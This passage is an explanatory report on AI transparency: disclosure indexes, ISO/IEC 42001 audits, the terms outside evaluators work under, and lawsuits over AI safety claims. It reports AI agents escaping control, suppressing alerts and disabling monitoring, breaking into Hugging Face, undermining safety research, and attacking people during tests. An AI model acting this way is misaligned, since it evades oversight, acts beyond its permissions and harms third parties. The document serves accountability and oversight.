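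| No card | Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

Kale and colleagues warn that a missing section doesn't mean missing safeguards. OpenAI made all three generators in the first two rows, and it seems unlikely that the company ignored child safety in DALL·E 3 and only began to address it with Sora. Kale and colleagues also share the worry that documentation can help offenders, in this case by showing them which generators are unprotected.

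*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) checks only what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI was the first to include one such measure, called uplift, in a standard release, the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Uplift is how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning. Anthropic also reports uplift but defines it differently, so readers can't compare the two companies' results, even though both would get credit in a simple count of disclosures.

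### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates companies by expert judgement rather than by counting. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including information sharing. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. Five companies answered the institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

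For the companies near the bottom, the two indexes disagree about the order:

| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

Some of these companies may have changed in the seven months between the two. The information-sharing grade also covers matters that have little to do with disclosure. Its ten indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, whether it answered the institute's own survey, and how it lobbies on safety laws. These may be reasonable things to care about, but a reader who wants to know how much a company publishes will learn more from the evidence for the relevant indicators, which the institute prints in an appendix, than from the letter grade.

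The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a D reflects broad agreement or an average of very different opinions.

### Why a high score doesn't show that a product is safe

The Transparency Index scores what companies disclose, so a buyer who uses it to choose the safer product can end up with the worse one. Suppose one company reports that its filter catches 55% of violent images, and another has a filter that catches 99% but doesn't disclose this. The first company earns the point on the index's indicator for the effect of safeguards, and the second doesn't. This is the right result for an index of transparency, because the public can act on the published figure.

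Researchers who count disclosures also rely on the company's word, and none of them claims otherwise. A developer that says it tested a model on 5,000 prompts gets the same point even if it used only 500.

Low scores are more useful to a buyer than high ones. A company that scores 14 may have a good product, but it has given outsiders almost nothing to check. A high score at least means that some statements are specific enough to test.

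### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

Vendors often answer questions about safety with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. A private certification firm audits the company and issues the certificate.

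The auditor starts by reviewing documents, including the AI policy, the method for assessing risks and impacts, and a "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving any out. The standard suggests 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality, testing, incident reports and information for users. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its policies. The company must correct any serious problems before it gets the certificate. Shorter audits follow each year, with a full one every three years.

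For the invented agent that sends email, the auditor might ask for the impact assessment, the test plan, the results, the name of the person who approved the release and the log of complaints. A competent auditor should notice if the team finished the impact assessment a week after launch and backdated it. This is a benefit of auditing, because readers can't detect the backdating from the public document.

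The auditor checks the company's records against a pass mark the company sets, and doesn't test the agent directly. If the company requires 90% of emails to reach the right person and its records show 91%, the agent can pass the audit while sending about one email in eleven to the wrong person. The certificate covers the management system, so it can't support a claim that any particular product is accurate or safe. The yearly audits in Illinois's new law will have a similar limit.

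A buyer shown a certificate should first read its scope, which may cover only one division or a few services and may not include the product for sale. The statement of applicability is also worth requesting, though the vendor doesn't have to publish it. The vendor chooses and pays its auditor, which can tempt the auditor to be lenient. National accreditation bodies reduce that temptation by supervising many audit firms, so the buyer should check that the certificate comes from an accredited one.

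### Repeating a test from outside

The most direct way to check a published score is to run the test again. This was awkward for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because the model has classifiers that stop it from answering some questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. Developers can have it pass those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports how refusals affected Fable 5's scores in tests by the company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, however, the two methods gave almost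 the same result, 75.14% and 74.92%.

Both science scores are correct. A student who uses Fable 5 with the fallback turned on gets roughly the performance measured by the 93% score, while a developer who hasn't set up the fallback gets roughly that measured by the 56% score. Neither score shows what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

Testing Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant ones, would answer that question, but most outsiders couldn't access it. For a while in June, they couldn't test Fable 5 either, because a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut down both versions worldwide.

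### Simula's critique of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Researchers who can't run a model can still read its system card closely. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without testing the models, it compared their card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how open and verifiable each was.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes three main complaints. The first is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The second is that the card's summary is reassuring even though the card contains evidence that safety had worsened in some respects. The third is that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test answers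 in its training data and had added a safeguard that weakened the model's work on certain advanced tasks without telling the user.

Simula's best example of worsening safety is a result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to study its behaviour. As with the improvement OpenAI reported for its child-safety classifier, the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Still, Simula has a good case that the finding belonged at the front of the document. Anthropic's executive summary describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and doesn't mention the AISI result.

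The complaint is weaker on two other points. Simula writes that the model had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm, but Anthropic acknowledges these "regressions" in its summary. Simula also writes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between its two predecessors on some tests of malicious attacks and set a record on an outside prompt injection benchmark. Both can be right, because a model can improve against one kind of attack and get worse against another, but the results are more mixed than Simula suggests.

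Simula found many of the same faults in other companies' documents. OpenAI and Google also publish results that outsiders can't reproduce, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines in safety. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test answers in its training data. Its card drew the criticism partly because it gave critics more to examine than a shorter document would have.

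Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Simula publicly, but it did change the hidden safeguard. In the first version of the card, Anthropic wrote that its limits on work to develop rival frontier models "will not be visible to the user". It revised the card on June 11, two days after publication, and replaced those limits with a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model. Users of Anthropic's own apps now see which model answered. Anyone who cites Simula on this point should mention the revision.

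Reading a document closely takes few resources and can reveal that its summary is more favorable than the results behind it. An independent party usually has to examine the model itself to discover that a reported result is false.

### The terms on which evaluators work

Some outsiders examine models before release, including AISI, its American counterpart and the non-profit METR. Only some of the companies in the Transparency Index allow this, and even at Anthropic, the company's own staff ran most of the tests on Mythos 5. The value of an outside evaluation depends largely on the terms the evaluator worked under.

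What outsiders can check depends mostly on their access. Anthropic gives evaluators different versions of a model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. An evaluator with only the public version might conclude that a model can't help with a weapon when it is only refusing to. For other questions, the evaluator needs company records more than the model. METR could hardly judge how much AI speeds up a company's research from the model alone, because the answer depends on how the staff use it. It therefore matters that OpenAI's pilot programme is more restrictive than the "employee level" access it promised.

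Outside evaluators usually have limited time. METR reported in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and that more effort might have drawn out better performance. A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks one, since a determined attacker with three months might find what an evaluator missed in three days. A system card that cites an outside test should therefore state how long the test lasted and whether the evaluator had the final version of the model.

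Outside evaluators vary in their right to publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5. Readers can't see what an approval process removed, although the requirement doesn't mean that OpenAI changed the conclusions, and companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. AISI has published its own account of Mythos 5 attacking real people during a test, which suggests that a government institute can release unflattering findings. When an evaluator's results appear only in the company's card, the company decides how prominent they are, as Simula's complaint about the AISI result illustrates.

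Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest for evaluators, but their dependence on companies for access may be more serious. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Both still need companies' goodwill, because access before release has mostly been voluntary. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might not get the next model, or might get it only two days before launch. Financial independence doesn't solve this problem, but a legal right to access would, and a contract covering several future models would help.

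Companies could make these terms visible by letting the evaluator add a short statement to the system card. With invented facts, it might read:

> We tested the final model, and a version without refusals, for 15 working days. We asked for the company's internal monitoring results and received about half of them. The company did not pay us, but it supplied computing credits. It could remove trade secrets from this statement, and removed one sentence, but it could not change our conclusions.

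A reader could tell from this that the evaluator examined the model seriously but had an incomplete view of how it behaved inside the company.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Even if a company hands over everything on a list, its employees may be the only people who know what the list leaves out. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely staff can talk to evaluators.

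OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1, writing that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three replied on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)).

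*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't specify what the researchers had shared or which policy they had broken.

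Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details, even though talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

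The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still send it a document that the rules forbid sharing, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI could strengthen its case by naming the rule and describing the kind of information involved, without revealing the information itself.

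The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. The researchers wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. If an engineer at OpenAI now gets a question from METR and isn't sure whether they're allowed to share a particular chart, the safe choice is to send nothing. METR may never learn that the chart exists, and its report will look just as complete without it.

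Clear rules on what staff may share would help both companies and outside evaluators. A company could give staff a written list of what they may share with a named evaluator, answer questions about unclear cases within a day, and promise not to punish anyone who follows the advice. The evaluator could report how many of its requests the company refused. A company with real secrets to protect would lose little by this, and its employees would know before sharing something whether it was allowed.

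## How regulators and courts hold companies to them

Outside evaluators can disagree with a company in public, but they can't force it to answer. Regulators and courts can, and a published document can gain legal force in three ways:

| Route | What the claimant has to show | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires companies to be accurate or to keep their published promises | The company broke the rule, even if nobody suffered harm | The regulator the law names |
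| Consumer law forbids deceptive claims | The claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | Consumer agencies, state attorneys general and sometimes customers |
| The document helps to prove what the company knew | The company knew of a danger, or should have, and didn't take reasonable care | Injured people, companies and states |

One sentence can create all three risks. Suppose a developer writes "We monitor every test of our most capable models" but doesn't do so. California could treat this as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53. A consumer agency could call it deceptive if customers relied on it. If a model escaped from a test and damaged another firm's servers, that firm could cite the sentence, whether or not it was true, to show that the developer knew it needed monitoring.

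### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without these safeguards.

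In the system card, OpenAI gave a narrower rule, writing that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI told Nolan that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

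OpenAI broke its promise if the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk. Even if the framework required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, as OpenAI reads it, this model must have lacked that autonomy for OpenAI to have complied. The evidence that it lacked autonomy is thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has treated other models as dangerous when it couldn't rule the danger out, and the same caution about autonomy would have triggered the safeguards here.

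The ambiguity may not help OpenAI much in court. The good-faith exemption in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code covers only misleading statements, not the separate duty to comply with the framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, though nobody knows whether a California court would treat a safety framework the same way. If the system card changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI should have published a revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

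A better rule would have settled both questions in advance. With an invented threshold, OpenAI could have written:

> We apply these safeguards to any model that we rate High for cybersecurity and that can work unaided for more than eight hours in our tests. If we can't measure this reliably, we apply them anyway.

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since, so the breach remains an allegation. Bonta did open a formal investigation into OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September and said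 his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three more breaches, which are easier for an outsider to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers.

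OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework, which it did apply to these models, is the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyber and biological risks, which both frameworks cover, but weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment results.

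### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Most AI products fall outside SB 53, but consumer law covers specific claims about almost any of them. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company over the claim.

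Pieces said its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the claimed limit of one severe error per 100,000 referred to summaries, it allowed for at most 54 severe errors. If it referred to sentences, and each summary had 20, it allowed for 1,080. Either way, by the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 300,000 checks without a severe error to support the figure. A hospital couldn't judge the claim without knowing what Pieces had counted, who did the checking and which errors it classed as "severe".

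Under the settlement, Pieces has to explain in its marketing what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, and disclose any known risk of error, according to State AG Report. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its metrics. The terms last five years, though the state can end them after one year if Pieces asks.

No court found that Pieces had deceived anyone. The Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found "deceptive claims", but also wrote that the metrics were only "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The public still doesn't know the true rate, and Texas could have served hospitals better by requiring Pieces to publish it.

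### Workado's 98% accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices, had stronger evidence in its case against Workado. The company claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate. Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025).

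Workado said it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model was trained almost entirely on academic writing. FKKS's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the agency approved a final consent order on August 28, 2025. Under the order, Workado can't advertise the detector's accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC case page still lists the case as "pending", even though the order is final.

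Workado might have avoided the case by stating in its product documentation that it had tested the tool on academic essays but not on other writing. A newspaper or a marketing firm would then have known not to rely on the 98% figure. Workado would also have lost some customers, which is presumably why companies avoid such statements.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. Their claims rest on consumer protection law, so the lawsuits also have to address what OpenAI told the public. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT "undergoes adequate safety testing", according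 to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks.

According to press accounts, the complaints attack OpenAI's general assurances of safety. The press accounts don't mention its system cards, but OpenAI could use them to show that it tested its models and disclosed their faults. The states could reply that a parent who reads that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers won't look for the exceptions in a long technical report. The states would have a good argument, since only 29% of end users in the Berkeley survey had heard of system cards.

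The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court granted those demands, it would in effect be ordering OpenAI to produce a safety case.

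OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect. It also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry. The company introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and the Associated Press noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and no court has ruled on the dispute yet.

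Florida had already sued in June, and its complaint shows how a company's own words can become evidence of what it knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by answering OpenAI's web page on parental controls with the words "Not so". Florida alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint supports this by citing the preparedness team's later admission that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Florida's claims include negligence as well as deception, so this admission could help its case even if OpenAI never lied about the testing.

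### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials had said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. This may help explain why the title page of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle still become part of the case.

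Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number would be more useful if "loss of control" were defined, since it could mean anything from a blocked web request to an attack on another company.

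Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites the company's early October report that agents inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack as proof of its openness.

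### Whether liability makes companies write less

A cautious lawyer could conclude from these cases that companies should publish as little as possible. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over the missing tiers only because OpenAI had promised to assign them. Microsoft's claim of "only a very small number" of potentially harmful images is so vague that a regulator would struggle to prove it false.

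This worry is less justified for favourable claims, where a little fear is healthy. If the Workado order leads another company to delete an untested accuracy figure, customers lose nothing of value. The worry is more justified for promises about future conduct, because a developer can avoid the GPT-5.3-Codex problem either by writing a precise framework or by promising only to "consider appropriate safeguards".

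Admissions of weakness are the hardest case. Suppose a company finds that its health chatbot gives a dangerous answer in three of every 1,000 tests. If it publishes the figure, an injured user can quote it in court. If it withholds the figure, the user's lawyers may obtain the test record anyway and argue that the company hid the danger. Withholding therefore protects the company mainly when nobody sues or the record stays hidden. Publishing also warns users, which can help the company's defence, though it doesn't excuse selling a product the company could easily have made safer.

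OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence on whether legal pressure makes companies more guarded. It published its research on supervision about a month after California's subpoena and a few weeks after the eight states sued, so legal pressure had not stopped it from publishing. In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the company may have become more guarded with the people who can penalise it. A better test would compare the number of specific promises in companies' frameworks before and after SB 53 took effect.

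One remedy is to protect candid disclosure. American courts already do something similar for repairs. A claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. A legislature could bar regulators from basing a fine on a weakness that the company promptly and accurately reported. The protection should apply only to fines. If it also kept the report out of lawsuits by injured people, a company could publish a known defect, leave it in the product and deprive the victims of their best evidence.

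The other remedy is to penalise omission, so that saying nothing is no longer the safe choice. Suppose a company expects publishing an unflattering test result to cost it $200,000 in legal claims. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a 10% chance of a fine for leaving out a required result has an expected cost of $100,000, so omitting it saves money. At a 30% chance, the expected cost rises to $300,000 and publishing is cheaper. Regulators can raise that chance at little cost by checking each document for blank fields.

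This works only for items that a law or settlement names, and SB 53's list leaves out known limitations and error rates. Companies can also fill in a required field with an empty answer, such as "Loss of control: tier 1" with no reasons. The Pieces settlement is a better model because it requires the definition and method behind a number. A legislature could also require the number itself and reserve the heaviest fines for companies that omit or falsify it. A company that honestly reported a bad result would then be in a better legal position than one that reported nothing.
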